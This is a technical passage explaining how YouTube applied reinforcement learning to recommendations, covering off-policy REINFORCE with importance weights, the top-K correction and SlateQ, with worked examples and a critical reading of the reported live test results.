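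Some of those recommenders were also deterministic, always making the same choice in the same situation. Such a system would record a probability of 1 for every choice, which would hide the variety in the logs as a whole. For example, one recommender might always show the clips to viewers like ours and supply nine homepages in ten, while another always shows them the bread and supplies the rest. The correction would then depend on the bread's overall frequency of 10%, which neither system would have recorded.

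Chen and colleagues train a second softmax to predict which video the mixture of old systems chose. It uses the same viewer state as the main policy, but they block its gradients from changing how the network computes that state, so that training it can't interfere with the main policy. When they gave the two softmaxes separate states, it took more computation and didn't improve any metric.

The two softmaxes learn from different examples. The behaviour model trains on every logged recommendation, including those nobody clicked, because otherwise it would estimate how often viewers click a video instead of how often they see it. The main policy trains only on videos with a non-zero reward, so an ignored recommendation gets no credit for later viewing.

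Estimating $\beta$ adds errors of its own, which are most harmful for rarely shown videos. If the true probability of showing the bread video is 0.005 but the model predicts 0.001, the weight becomes 300 instead of 60.

### Capping the weights

Large weights make training erratic even when the estimate of $\beta$ is perfect. With a weight of 60, one viewer who fell asleep and left the bread series playing would count as much as 60 people doing the same under the new policy. Chen and colleagues cap each weight at a limit $c$, which they set to $e^3$, or about 20, in production.

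The cap cuts the bread's total weighted return from 65,580 to about 22,000, while the clips' total stays at 84,000. It therefore restores some of the bias that the weights were supposed to remove, and this bias is against the videos that the old systems showed least. Chen and colleagues also tried to stabilize training by rescaling the weights in each batch by their sum, and by penalizing the new policy for moving away from the old one, but neither method brought any further gain.

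### Adding some randomness

To gather data on videos that never appear in the logs, Chen and colleagues use Boltzmann exploration, which samples videos according to the policy's own probabilities instead of always taking the most probable ones. Videos with slightly lower scores then appear fairly often, while absurd choices almost never do. They rejected the simplest method, occasionally showing a video picked at random from the whole catalogue, because it would probably produce inappropriate recommendations.

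The system chooses videos from a shortlist of the highest-scoring ones rather than from the whole catalogue. The shortlist is much longer than the number of videos it needs, and the system recomputes their probabilities as if no others existed. It always nominates the few at the top and fills the remaining places by sampling from the rest of the shortlist. This limits the risk of bad recommendations, but a good video with a very low score has no chance of being nominated by this generator and can reach viewers only through another part of YouTube.

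### The live tests

Chen and colleagues first tested whether the randomness did harm. They sampled recommendations for a small group of users and gave the others the top-scoring videos from the same model. ViewTime, the total time users spent watching, didn't change significantly. This test couldn't show a benefit for learning, because training was the same for both groups. The 0.07% gain described earlier came from a later test, in which the exploratory data was also used in training. The team expected a larger gain from the full launch but gave no figure for it.

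With random sampling now in production, the researchers tested the importance weights. The control model weighted each example by its return alone, while the test model multiplied that weight by $\pi/\beta$. Both models learned from all the traffic, and the control system generated nearly all of it because the test group was small.

When Chen and colleagues ranked videos by how often the control model nominated them, the test model drew almost three times as large a share of its nominations from outside the top ranks as the control model did. This matches the simulation, where the correction moved probability away from items that were merely common. The figure covers only nominations, and the ranker still decided which of them people saw.

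Viewers' behaviour changed much less. ViewTime again showed no significant change, while the number of videos viewed rose by 0.53%. Chen and colleagues take the extra views as a sign that users were "getting more enjoyment", but the evidence for that seems weak. If total time stayed flat, people spent about half a percent less time on each video. They may have found more videos they wanted to try or given up on videos sooner. YouTube had stopped using views as its main measure in 2012 because it couldn't tell from view counts which of these was happening.

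ViewTime may have stayed flat because the standard correction aims for the single best video, while a page has room for many. The team next added a multiplier to account for showing $K$ videos at once. After that change was in production, they tested raising the cap from $e^3$ to $e^5$ (about 20 to 148), which reduced ViewTime by 0.52%. Their explanation is that, with the higher cap, the model could overfit to a few logged choices that had earned high rewards by chance.

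These percentages can't be added together to give the total effect of reinforcement learning, because each test started from a different system. The changes also interact. Random sampling makes rare videos appear more often in the logs, which shrinks their importance weights, so the correction might have had a different effect without random sampling.

The *Survey* notes that no experiment compared the finished system with the supervised recommender that preceded it. The experiments also didn't compare rewarding later viewing with rewarding only the immediate response, since the test and control models always used the same reward function. The results therefore don't show how much YouTube gained by rewarding later viewing.

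### Does the bias matter?

YouTube's gradient is biased because it ignores changes in visited states and later choices, uses an estimated $\beta$ and caps the weights. A policy trained on a biased gradient may settle on the wrong videos. But the cap test is some evidence that bias isn't the main problem, because the model with the higher cap had less bias and did worse. It remains unclear whether another method could reduce the bias without making training so erratic.

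Gupta and colleagues study ways to reduce the estimate's variance without adding bias. The simplest is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from every return. In the two-video example, subtracting 15 changes the step for a showing of the clips from 3.6 to −0.9, and for a showing of the bread from 15.3 to 4.8. The individual steps are much smaller, but their average is still 2.07. Gupta and colleagues derive the constant that reduces the variance most, and in simulated recommendation tasks it made learning substantially faster. However, their method treats every recommendation as a separate problem, so it does not address later choices in a session.

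Liang and Vlassis, of Netflix and Adobe, have nearly the opposite worry. They argue that capped one-step weights push the new policy so far from the old one that the logs provide little evidence of how it will perform. They trained several policies on film ratings from 472,987 Netflix users and measured how far each had moved from the old policy, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. The policy with importance weights, capped at 30, had moved 0.504, and the one without weights 0.094. To compare rewards, they filled in the missing ratings with a statistical model and estimated a reward per recommendation of 0.696 for the old policy, 0.727 for the uncorrected policy and 0.690 for the corrected one.

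They propose dropping the weights and adding an adjustable penalty for moving away from the old policy. Their best version scored 0.739. They caution against relying on the exact ranking of the policies, since most of the ratings are guesses and they didn't test the policies on live users. On YouTube, the corrected model also moved a long way from its predecessor, yet didn't lose a significant amount of watch time. An offline forecast is less trustworthy when a policy is far from the old one, but the distance alone doesn't make the policy bad.

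Other researchers have tried to put back what the approximation leaves out. *Generalized Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2019) derives an unbiased estimate of a policy gradient from another policy's data, but its tests used simulated robots. The closest test for recommenders comes from outside YouTube, in a July 2026 paper by Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*. The six researchers, five at AI VK in Moscow and one at HSE University, used a public dataset of five billion interactions with a music service. They rewarded each recommended track with 1 for a like plus up to 0.1 for the share of the track the person heard.

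Their method multiplies the weight for the current track by the weights for several later tracks in the session. Using only the current track's weight gives the approximation of Chen and colleagues, and each additional weight corrects for one more later choice. To score a policy without deploying it, they combined reweighted logs with a model that predicts how listeners respond, so that errors in one can partly offset errors in the other.

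| Factors in the weight | Estimated return per session |
|---|---|
| None (no correction) | 0.6130 |
| 1 | 0.6250 |
| 5 | 0.6292 |
| 10 | 0.6306 |
| 15 | 0.6295 |

By this estimate, correcting for later choices helped a little, with ten factors scoring 0.9% higher than one. But about two thirds of the total improvement came from the first factor, which YouTube already used. Returns stopped rising after ten factors, perhaps because products of more factors were too noisy.

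Even the small gain is uncertain. Matveev and colleagues give no margin of error for these estimates, and the estimated return fell from 0.6306 to 0.6249 when they raised the cap on the weights from 0.5 to 5, then returned to 0.6306 at a cap of 10. That dip is as large as the difference between one factor and ten. Their main experiments used a cap of 0.5, so the correction could reduce the influence of sessions that the new policy would be unlikely to produce, but it couldn't raise any weight above one half. In the Spanish example, the correction would not have multiplied the rare sessions with both lessons by 50.

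The method doesn't fully correct for how often the new policy would reach each state either, because it leaves out the weights for earlier tracks in a session. Matveev and colleagues nevertheless say that processing each listener's whole history at once avoids this bias. They acknowledge that all their results are offline and plan to compare them with A/B tests on a short-video platform.

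## Recommending several videos at once: the top-K correction

The standard off-policy correction trains a policy to find the single best video. When the policy recommends one video, the average return is $\sum_a \pi(a)R(a)$. Moving probability from a worse video to the best one always raises this average, so training continues until the best video has nearly all the probability. In the earlier example, the policy would pick the bread episode every time, although the clips have more than half its return. That is the right choice for a single slot, but YouTube shows viewers a page of videos, and a second copy of the bread episode adds nothing to the page.

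### Too many possible pages

The direct solution is to treat a whole page, or slate, as one action and learn which slates have the highest returns. But a catalogue of one million videos contains about $5 \times 10^{82}$ different sets of 16, so the logs would almost never contain the page that a new policy would choose. *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation* (2016) calculates that the number of logged pages needed for ordinary importance weighting grows exponentially with the number of slots. Its own method needs far fewer pages, roughly proportional to the number of slots times the number of candidates, because it assumes that each video in each slot adds a fixed amount to the page's reward. The paper argues that any method for large slates has to assume something about the page or its users.

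Chen and colleagues assume that a viewer interacts with at most one video on a page, so at most one has a non-zero return. They also assume that a video's expected return doesn't depend on which other videos are on the page. Under these assumptions, the expected return of a page is the sum of the expected returns of its videos, and the model can keep learning about videos one at a time.

The first assumption fails if someone watches the comedy clips for 12 minutes, goes back to the same homepage and opens the bread episode, which leads to 24 minutes of viewing. A return includes everything watched afterwards, so without discounting, the clips have a return of 36 and the bread episode has a return of 24. These returns add up to 60 minutes, but the viewer watched only 36.

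The second assumption fails when a page shows two nearly identical videos, such as two uploads of the same boxing knockout. If 30% of viewers would click either video when it is shown alone, about 30% will click one or the other when both appear, but the assumption implies 60%.

### How often videos affect each other

Chen and colleagues note that the second assumption holds if the viewer and the later stages of the system inspect each item independently. YouTube's experience suggests that they often don't. In *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes* (2018), Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues observe that many recommenders produce lists full of very similar items. They re-ranked YouTube's results with a determinantal point process, a statistical model that gives a set a lower probability the more alike its members are. The usual form multiplies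 a pair's score by $1-s^2$, where $s$ is the similarity between the two videos, so two identical videos together score zero. Wilhelm and colleagues report that engagement increased substantially in both the short and long term. If returns were independent and the original scores were accurate, swapping a near-duplicate for a lower-scoring video could only have reduced engagement.

Facebook had the same problem with its video feed. According to *CAViaR* (2023), models trained to predict engagement tend to rank very similar videos at the top, and a model that scores videos individually can't account for the rest of the list. Facebook's method estimates how much a lack of variety reduces engagement with each video and adjusts the scores accordingly.

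Videos can also compete without being alike. In the simulations of *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Attention for Slate Markov Decision Processes* (2015), agents that evaluated whole slates did much better than agents that filled the slate with the individually best actions. The simpler agents kept including options that users were likely to choose but were worth less than the top pick. On YouTube, the comedy clips might similarly draw people away from the bread episode. Ie and colleagues prove that, when videos compete for the viewer's choice, a page filled by individual scores can be arbitrarily worse than the best page.

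*Probabilistic Rank and Reward* (2022) keeps the first assumption but drops the second. It models a user who looks at the whole slate and interacts with at most one item, and it calls independence restrictive. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (2022) points out that which assumption is reasonable depends on the interface and on how people use it. People may also behave too differently for one assumption to fit them all. The music service that Matveev and colleagues studied avoids the problem because it plays one track at a time.

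### The chance that a video appears

With the two assumptions in place, the model needs the probability that each video appears on the page. Chen and colleagues suppose that the system fills a page by drawing $K$ times from the policy, independently, and then removing duplicates. A single draw misses video $a$ with probability $1-\pi(a)$, so all $K$ draws miss it with probability $(1-\pi(a))^K$. The chance that it appears at least once is therefore

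$$\alpha(a) = 1-(1-\pi(a))^K$$

The expected return of the page is $\sum_a \alpha(a)R(a)$. To find its gradient, the chain rule first differentiates $\alpha$ with respect to $\pi$:

$$\lambda_K(a) = \frac{d\alpha(a)}{d\pi(a)} = K(1-\pi(a))^{K-1}$$

Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient of the page's return is $\sum_a \lambda_K(a)\,\pi(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)$. This is the ordinary REINFORCE gradient with one extra multiplier. To learn from logs, the program again multiplies by the importance weight, so that each logged recommendation contributes

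$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}\;\lambda_K(s,a)\;R\;\nabla\log\pi(a \mid s)$$

At $K=1$ the multiplier is 1, which gives back the standard correction. At $K=16$, the value YouTube used, it varies widely:

| Probability per draw, $\pi$ | Chance of appearing, $\alpha$ | Multiplier, $\lambda_{16}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 15.8 |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 81.5% | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 99.7% | 0.08 |

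The multiplier falls below 1 once a video's probability per draw passes about 0.17. At 0.3, the video is already almost certain to appear, so raising its probability further gains almost nothing. The multiplier nearly stops training from raising it, which leaves probability for other good videos.

The catalogue has millions of videos, so almost all of them have tiny probabilities and a multiplier close to 16. Multiplying nearly every update by the same number mostly makes the training steps bigger. The difference between videos matters more: a favourite with a probability of 0.3 gets about 1/200 of the multiplier of an obscure video.

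The multiplier doesn't make the page varied, though. Suppose two uploads of the knockout have returns of 10 and 9.9, and a different video has a return of 8. With two slots, the objective is highest when their probabilities are about 39%, 38% and 23%, so a system that showed the two most probable videos would show the same fight twice.

### Two slots and ten videos

Chen and colleagues illustrate the correction with a second simulation. There are ten items: the first has a reward of 10, the second a reward of 9, and the other eight a reward of 1 each. The old policy picks every item equally often, so no item is overrepresented in the logs. The new policy recommends two items at once.

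The standard correction puts nearly all the probability on the first item and leaves the other nine close to zero. Their importance weights shrink with their probabilities, so training barely responds to their rewards. In principle the second item still ranks above the other eight, but the policy, as Chen and colleagues put it, "loses track of the difference" between it and the rest.

The top-2 objective has a different maximum. Write $p$ for the first item's probability and give the remainder to the second. At the best split, moving a little probability from one to the other changes nothing, so

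$$2 \cdot 10\,(1-p) = 2 \cdot 9\,p, \qquad p = \tfrac{10}{19}$$

The first item gets 52.6% and the second gets 47.4%. The other eight get nothing, because giving probability to any of them would raise the objective at a rate of only 2, compared with about 9.5 for each of the first two.

| | Standard correction | Top-2 objective |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first item | nearly 100% | 52.6% |
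| Probability of the second item | nearly 0% | 47.4% |
| Average reward of a page made by two random draws | 10 | 14.3 |

A page with both items has a reward of 19. The average is lower because two independent draws pick the same item about half the time, and removing the duplicate leaves only one item on the page. A system that showed the two most probable items would always get 19.

The paper's chart of the learned policy has no printed values, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reads it as roughly 0.6 and 0.4, somewhat more lopsided than the exact optimum. The discrepancy is minor, because a split of 60% and 40% has an average reward of 14.16, less than 1% below the maximum, and training could gain little by moving closer to the optimum. The printed update rule mistakenly uses the importance weight of the item whose score is changing instead of that of the logged item.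 Followed literally, it would leave the first item at 37% under the standard correction, so the program behind the chart must have used the right weight.

The simulation also seems to conflict with the assumption that at most one video earns a reward, since a page with both good items earns two rewards. The simulation and the assumption are compatible if the rewards are averages across viewers. For example, half of the viewers might watch the first video for 20 minutes, while another 45% watch the second for 20 minutes.

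### The live tests

On YouTube, Chen and colleagues compared a model trained with $K=16$ to the previous model, which used only the standard correction. ViewTime rose by 0.85%, the largest increase they report for any of their changes, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%. Since both models used the same reward function, the gain in watch time came from how the new model spread its probability across videos.

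After the new model went into production, the researchers tested other values of $K$ against it. Four of the results below come from one five-day experiment, and the $K=8$ result comes from a follow-up.

| $K$ | ViewTime compared with $K=16$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.66% |
| 2 | −0.35% |
| 8 | +0.15% |
| 16 | (production model) |
| 32 | about the same |

Setting $K=1$, which removes the correction, undid most of the original gain, and this is good evidence that the gain was real. The loss needn't match the gain exactly, because the $K=1$ model in the later test learned from logs that the $K=16$ system had helped to produce. Raising $K$ from 1 to 2 recovers nearly half the loss, and there is no sign of further improvement beyond 8.

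The ten-item simulation suggests why a larger $K$ might not help. With 16 draws instead of two, the best probabilities for the same rewards would be about 21% for the first item, 20% for the second and 7% for each of the others. When there are many draws, the good videos are almost certain to appear anyway, so maximizing the objective means giving some of the draws to mediocre ones.

$K$ is also only loosely related to what viewers see. The formula for $\alpha$ assumes independent draws from the whole policy, but the live system draws only some of its nominations at random, and the ranker then selects which ones reach the page. In practice, $K$ controls how evenly the policy spreads its probability, and engineers can find a good value only by testing.

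The *Survey* points out that Chen and colleagues published only watch time and view counts for the comparison with the standard correction. They did not report how varied the recommendations were or how much the two models' nominations overlapped. They attribute the gain to a better page as a whole. This is plausible given the mathematics, but there is no direct evidence that the pages became more varied.

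### More time and fewer views

If total viewing time rises by 0.85% while views fall by 0.16%, the average time per view rises by about 1%. That would add six seconds to a ten-minute view.

ViewTime covers all viewing, so the gain wasn't just viewing that moved from another generator's videos to this one's. People opened slightly fewer videos, so more clicks can't explain the gain either.

Viewers may have benefited by finding what they wanted sooner and watching more of it. But the figures would look the same if the model had nominated longer videos, or more videos like the hypothetical video C, which people leave running and later regret choosing.

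In their previous test, Chen and colleagues took a rise in views with flat watch time as a sign of more enjoyment. In this test, views fell and watch time rose, and they again describe a better experience. Both interpretations could be right, but views and watch time alone can't establish either. To check them, YouTube would need to know how long the videos were and how much of each people watched, and have some indication of whether people were glad they had watched.

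The gain may also have been very uneven. About one viewer in a hundred, with otherwise average habits, might have nearly doubled their viewing while the rest watched as much as before.

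## SlateQ: valuing a page by what viewers do next

The top-K correction assumes that a video's return doesn't depend on the videos shown beside it. In 2019 Ie and colleagues published SlateQ, a method that models how the videos shown together affect which one the viewer chooses, but still learns the value of each video separately. They tested it in YouTube's ranker. Paul Covington, who had worked on both the 2016 ranker and the REINFORCE system, co-wrote the paper.

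### How a viewer chooses from a page

SlateQ needs a *user choice model*, a formula for the probability that a viewer in state $s$ picks video $i$ from page $A$. Ie and colleagues mostly use one in which every video has a weight $v(s,i)$ that measures its appeal to that viewer:

$$P(i \mid s,A) = \frac{v(s,i)}{v(s,\bot) + \sum_{j \in A} v(s,j)}$$

The symbol $\bot$ stands for the *null choice* of picking nothing, which is available on every page and has its own weight. If the null choice has a weight of 4 and the page has two videos with weights of 3 and 1, the viewer picks the first video with probability 3/8, the second with probability 1/8, and nothing with probability 1/2. YouTube could take the weights from its existing model, which predicted how likely a viewer was to click each video.

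Under this formula, adding a video to a page lowers the probability of every other option. That is more realistic than assuming the videos don't affect each other, but it still overestimates clicks on near-duplicates. For the two uploads of the same boxing knockout, it implies that 46% of viewers would click one or the other, compared with a realistic 30% and the 60% implied by independence. The model also ignores a video's position on the page, as *MultiSlot ReRanker* (2024) points out.

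### From the value of a page to the value of a video

A *Q-value* is the expected return from taking an action in a given state and then following a fixed policy. In this case the action is a whole page:

$$Q(s,A) = R(s,A) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,A)\,V(s')$$

$R(s,A)$ is the expected immediate reward, $P(s' \mid s,A)$ is the probability that the viewer's next state is $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the expected return from that state onwards.

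There are far too many possible pages to learn a separate Q-value for each. Two of the three methods in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Attention for Slate Markov Decision Processes* avoid this problem by treating each action as something the system could carry out alone. Ie and colleagues object that a recommender would then have to force people to watch a particular video. They make two other assumptions:

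- **Single choice.** The viewer picks one item from each page, which may be the null choice.
- **Dependence on the chosen item only.** The reward and the viewer's next state depend on what the viewer picked, and the rest of the page has no further influence on them.

Together, these assumptions let us write both parts of the page's value as averages over the viewer's possible choices:

$$R(s,A) = \sum_{i} P(i \mid s,A)\,R(s,i), \qquad P(s' \mid s,A) = \sum_{i} P(i \mid s,A)\,P(s' \mid s,i)$$

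Substituting them into the definition of $Q(s,A)$ and collecting the terms for each item gives

$$Q(s,A) = \sum_{i} P(i \mid s,A)\Big[R(s,i) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,i)\,V(s')\Big]$$

The expression in brackets is the video's long-term value (LTV), written $\bar Q(s,i)$. It is the return to expect once the viewer has chosen that video, and it doesn't depend on the rest of the page. Therefore

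$$Q(s,A) = \sum_{i} P(i \mid s,A)\,\bar Q(s,i)$$

The system can now learn one LTV per video and use the choice model to work out the value of any page.

The single-choice assumption is fairly safe on YouTube, where people play one video at a time. If someone returns to the homepage for a second video, the system logs a new choice in a new state. This avoids the earlier double counting for the viewer who watched the clips and then went back for the bread episode. SlateQ credits the first choice with its own 12 minutes plus the 24 that followed, for the correct total of 36.

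The other assumption is less secure. Ie and colleagues admit that a thumbnail can make people curious even if they don't click it, though they expect this to matter much less than the videos people watch. The assumption also covers viewers who pick nothing. If a page full of junk annoys someone so much that they avoid YouTube for a week, SlateQ treats the visit like any other without a click and doesn't count the lost week against the page.

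### A page with two slots

Take three new videos, A, B and C, with values in minutes. The null choice has a weight of 4 and a value of 0. (The zero is a simplification, since someone who clicks nothing tonight may come back tomorrow.)

| Video | Choice weight | Immediate value | LTV |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 7 |

A is the most appealing, but viewers leave after watching it. Few people choose B, but those who do go on to watch much more. A page with B and C has a long-term value of

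$$\frac{1 \cdot 20 + 2 \cdot 7}{4+1+2} = \frac{34}{7} = 4.86$$

The same calculation for each possible pair gives:

| Page | Chance that the viewer picks a video | Immediate value | Long-term value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 2.25 | 4.00 |
| A and C | 56% | 2.44 | 2.89 |
| B and C | 43% | 2.29 | 4.86 |

A myopic recommender shows A and C. SlateQ shows B and C, which get fewer clicks and about 6% less immediate viewing, but 68% more viewing in the long run.

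If the page had a third slot, filling it with A would lower the page's long-term value from 4.86 to 4.60. A would attract some viewers who would otherwise have picked nothing, but it would also draw others away from B. Adding a video raises a page's value only if the video's LTV is higher than the page's value without it.

### Learning long-term values

SlateQ learns LTVs by comparing one page visit with the next. Suppose that a viewer in state $s$ chooses video $i$, which earns reward $r$, and later arrives in state $s'$ and sees page $A'$. The system then updates its estimate:

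$$\bar Q(s,i) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\bar Q(s,i) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \sum_{j \in A'} P(j \mid s',A')\,\bar Q(s',j)\Big)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ controls how far each observation moves the estimate. If someone watches B for 6 minutes and the next page has an estimated value of 14, then at $\gamma = 0.9$ the target is $6 + 0.9 \cdot 14 = 18.6$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate for B moves from 20 to 19.86.

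This method is a form of SARSA, named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action. It uses the estimated value of the next page in place of everything that follows, so it doesn't have to wait for the viewer's session to end. But errors in one estimate can spread to others. Li (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Applications*, describes a "deadly triad" that can make training unstable: learning from another policy's data, using a neural network (or another approximation) for the values, and updating estimates from other estimates. SARSA avoids the first because it estimates values for the policy that produced the data. In the live system, Ie and colleagues also computed the targets for these updates with a separate copy of the network, which they refreshed only periodically.

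LTV measures how much engagement a video leads to when the existing system makes all the later recommendations. As with the REINFORCE approximation, the first lesson of the Spanish course therefore ranks below the comedy sketch until repeated retraining makes the system recommend the second lesson after it more often.

Q-learning, the other version of SlateQ, uses the value of the best page the system could have shown next instead of the value of the next page in the logs. In principle, it can learn the value of showing the two lessons in order before any system has regularly done so. But it has to search for the best page every time it updates an estimate.

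### Finding the best page

A ranker with 1,000 candidates and ten slots can't check every possible page. Let $x_i$ be 1 if video $i$ is on the page and 0 otherwise. For a page with $k$ slots, the task is to maximize

$$\frac{\sum_i x_i\,v_i\,\bar Q_i}{v_\bot + \sum_i x_i\,v_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i = k$$

Shops face a similar problem when they choose which products to stock, and Ie and colleagues borrow the solution from research on product lines. Allowing each $x_i$ to be any fraction between 0 and 1 makes the problem easier without changing the best answer. The remaining difficulty is the division. Setting $t = 1/(v_\bot + \sum_i x_i v_i)$ and $y_i = t x_i$ removes it and leaves a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve efficiently:

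$$\max \sum_i y_i\,v_i\,\bar Q_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad t\,v_\bot + \sum_i y_i\,v_i = 1, \quad \sum_i y_i = kt, \quad 0 \le y_i \le t$$

In the example above, the solution has $t = y_B = y_C = 1/7$ and $y_A = 0$, so the page contains B and C.

Both the long paper and the conference version, *SLATEQ* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), omit the limit $y_i \le t$ from the printed program. Without it, the program could in effect put B in both slots and return a value of 6.67. The code presumably included the limit, since this exact method gave the best results in the simulations.

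A production recommender has only tens of milliseconds to build a page, so Ie and colleagues also tried two faster rules. The *top-k rule* multiplies each video's weight by its LTV and shows the $k$ videos with the highest products. Here A scores 12, B scores 20 and C scores 14, so the rule correctly picks B and C. The *greedy rule* fills one slot at a time with the video that gives the partly filled page the highest value.

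Both rules can miss the best page. Suppose the null choice has a weight of 1, a popular video has a weight of 2 and an LTV of 0.8, and two other videos each have a weight of 1 and an LTV of 1. Both rules pick the popular video first and end up with a page worth 0.65, while a page with the other two videos is worth 0.667.

The top-k rule credits a video for every viewer it attracts, including those who would have chosen something better. If $\lambda$ is the value of the best page, the correct score is $v_i(\bar Q_i - \lambda)$, which counts only how much a video's LTV exceeds that value. With $\lambda = 0.667$, the popular video scores 0.27 and each of the others scores 0.33. The top-k rule can't use this score because $\lambda$ isn't known in advance.

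The loss in this example is only 2.5%, but it can be much larger. Suppose there is a single slot and the null choice has a weight of 0.01. One video has a weight of 1 and an LTV of 0.02, and another has a weight of 0.01 and an LTV of 1. The top-k rule picks the first video, which gives a value of about 0.02, although the second would give 0.5.

### Simulated viewers

Ie and colleagues first tested SlateQ on simulated users, who see three documents at a time, chosen from ten candidates. Each document belongs to one of 20 topics. On average, documents on 14 of the topics are low quality and those on the other six are high quality. A user can see a document's topic before choosing it, but not its quality.

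Each user starts a session with 200 units of time. A document of average quality 0 uses 4 units, one of quality 3 uses 0.8, and one of quality −3 uses 7.2, so good documents make the session longer. Choosing a document also shifts the user's interest in its topic, more often strengthening an existing like or dislike than weakening it. A recommender can therefore gain by steering users towards the high-quality topics, even if they prefer others at first.

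| Recommender | Average return | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 159.2 | −0.59 |
| Myopic, top-k pages | 166.3 | −0.54 |
| SARSA, top-k pages (the version tested live) | 168.4 | −0.49 |
| SARSA, greedy pages | 172.1 | −0.39 |
| Q-learning, exact pages | 174.6 | −0.31 |

The version that YouTube later tested beat the myopic recommender by 1.3%, and the best version beat it by 5%. Switching SARSA from top-k to greedy pages raised the return by 3.7, while replacing immediate values with long-term values under the top-k rule raised it by 2.1. Greedy pages didn't help the myopic recommender.

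In the simulation, the recommender could see each user's interests and each document's quality exactly, which made its task easier than on YouTube. The results also don't show whether the long-term recommenders gained by picking better documents for the interests users already had or by changing those interests. The simulator was built to allow both, so it can't show how real viewers respond.

In another simulation, Ie and colleagues compared SlateQ with ordinary Q-learning that treats each of the 1,140 possible combinations of three topics as a separate action. SlateQ had an average return of 170.7, against 164.2 for whole-page learning and 160.6 for random pages, and whole-page learning took about six times as long to train. The conference paper by Ie and colleagues adds that whole-page learning had a predicted click rate of only 0.57, compared with 0.71 for SlateQ. It recommended slightly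 better documents, but ones that interested users less. (The two versions of the paper disagree on whether SlateQ used top-k or greedy pages here.)

### When the choice model is wrong

Real viewers may not consider a whole page at once. Ie and colleagues therefore tested SlateQ on simulated users who start at the top and move down, with each position 35% less likely to get their attention than the one above. SlateQ still used the original choice model, both in training and to build its pages.

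| Recommender | Average return |
|---|---|
| Random | 159.9 |
| Myopic, top-k pages | 163.6 |
| SARSA, top-k pages | 166.8 |
| Q-learning, top-k pages | 166.5 |
| Q-learning, exact pages | 167.6 |

Long-term values still helped, and SARSA's lead over the myopic recommender grew. But the exact method's advantage over SARSA with top-k pages fell from 6.2 to 0.8. A page that is optimal under the wrong choice model may be no better than a roughly good one.

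Ie and colleagues also suggest that SARSA may tolerate a wrong choice model better than Q-learning, which uses the model to search for the best page during training. That seems plausible, but the evidence is weak. With top-k pages, the two methods tied at 168.4 when the model was right and differed by only 0.3 when it was wrong.

This test changed how the simulated users chose, but SlateQ's two assumptions still held. Users picked at most one document per page, and the documents they didn't pick had no effect on what users did next.

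### Three weeks on the homepage

Ie and colleagues then tested SARSA with top-k pages on YouTube's homepage for three weeks. They compared a small share of users who saw its recommendations with users who got the production ranker, which scored videos partly by predicted immediate engagement. The test ranker replaced that prediction with an estimate of LTV and kept the other predictions, such as clicks. Both rankers used the same network structure and information about viewers and videos.

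The SlateQ experiment is unusually informative because, unlike the REINFORCE tests by Chen and colleagues, it compared a model that counted later viewing with one that didn't.

Engagement was significantly higher with the new ranker throughout the three weeks, and sessions had more engagement time. The increase came mainly from videos near the top of the page. The top three positions accounted for about 95% of engagement, so position matters a great deal on YouTube, even though the choice model ignores it. The system partly made up for this by ordering videos by weight times LTV, from highest to lowest.

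Neither version of the paper states how large the increase was. The conference version charts daily gains on an axis that runs from 0.2% to 1.2%, which suggests that the gains were around 1% or less. Ie and colleagues also don't define their engagement measure or give the number of users, the discount factor, or the number of days over which they counted later viewing. They don't report whether viewers watched more videos or longer ones, or whether they were more satisfied.

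It is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from looking further ahead. LTVs are usually larger than immediate values because they include later engagement. If the ranker added up its predictions, replacing an immediate value with an LTV would also have given engagement more weight relative to the other predictions, unless the engineers rescaled it. A myopic ranker with the same extra weight on engagement would have been a useful second control.

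The printed training algorithm also differs from the theory by leaving out the null choice when it estimates the next page's value. It divides each video's predicted click rate by the sum of the rates for all videos on the page, as if the viewer were certain to choose one. In the earlier example, this would raise the estimated value of a page with B and C from 4.86 to 11.33. If YouTube ran the algorithm as printed, it gave later visits too much weight compared with the current one. Engagement still rose, so the estimates were good enough to improve the ranking.

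### SlateQ and REINFORCE

The two systems do different jobs in the recommendation pipeline, so YouTube could have used both at once.

| | REINFORCE system | SlateQ |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Candidate generator | Ranker |
| Number of videos to choose from | Millions | About 1,000 |
| What it learns | The probability of recommending each video | The LTV of each video once a viewer chooses it |
| How it counts later viewing | Adds up rewards from the logs | Uses its estimate for the next page |
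| How it handles several videos at once | Assumes independent returns and applies the top-K multiplier | Models competition between videos |

REINFORCE is policy-based, so it directly adjusts the probabilities of recommending videos, while SlateQ is value-based. REINFORCE needs importance weights to stop it favouring videos just because they appear often in the logs. A value-based method estimates each video's value separately, so having only 50 logged examples of the bread episode makes the episode's estimate less reliable but doesn't systematically lower it. However, the ranker then shows the videos with the highest estimates, and some of those will be high by luck.

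SlateQ's ranker runs a neural network on information about the viewer and each candidate video. That is practical for about 1,000 videos but would take a great deal of computation for the millions that the REINFORCE system covers with its fast approximate search.

No experiment compares the two methods directly, and their published gains came from different systems and measures. Chen and colleagues chose a policy-based method because value-based ones can be unstable, but the SlateQ test showed that a value-based ranker could run successfully on YouTube for three weeks. Researchers have continued to develop both approaches. Matveev and colleagues were still extending REINFORCE in 2026, and YouTube's more recent watch-page ranker is value-based.

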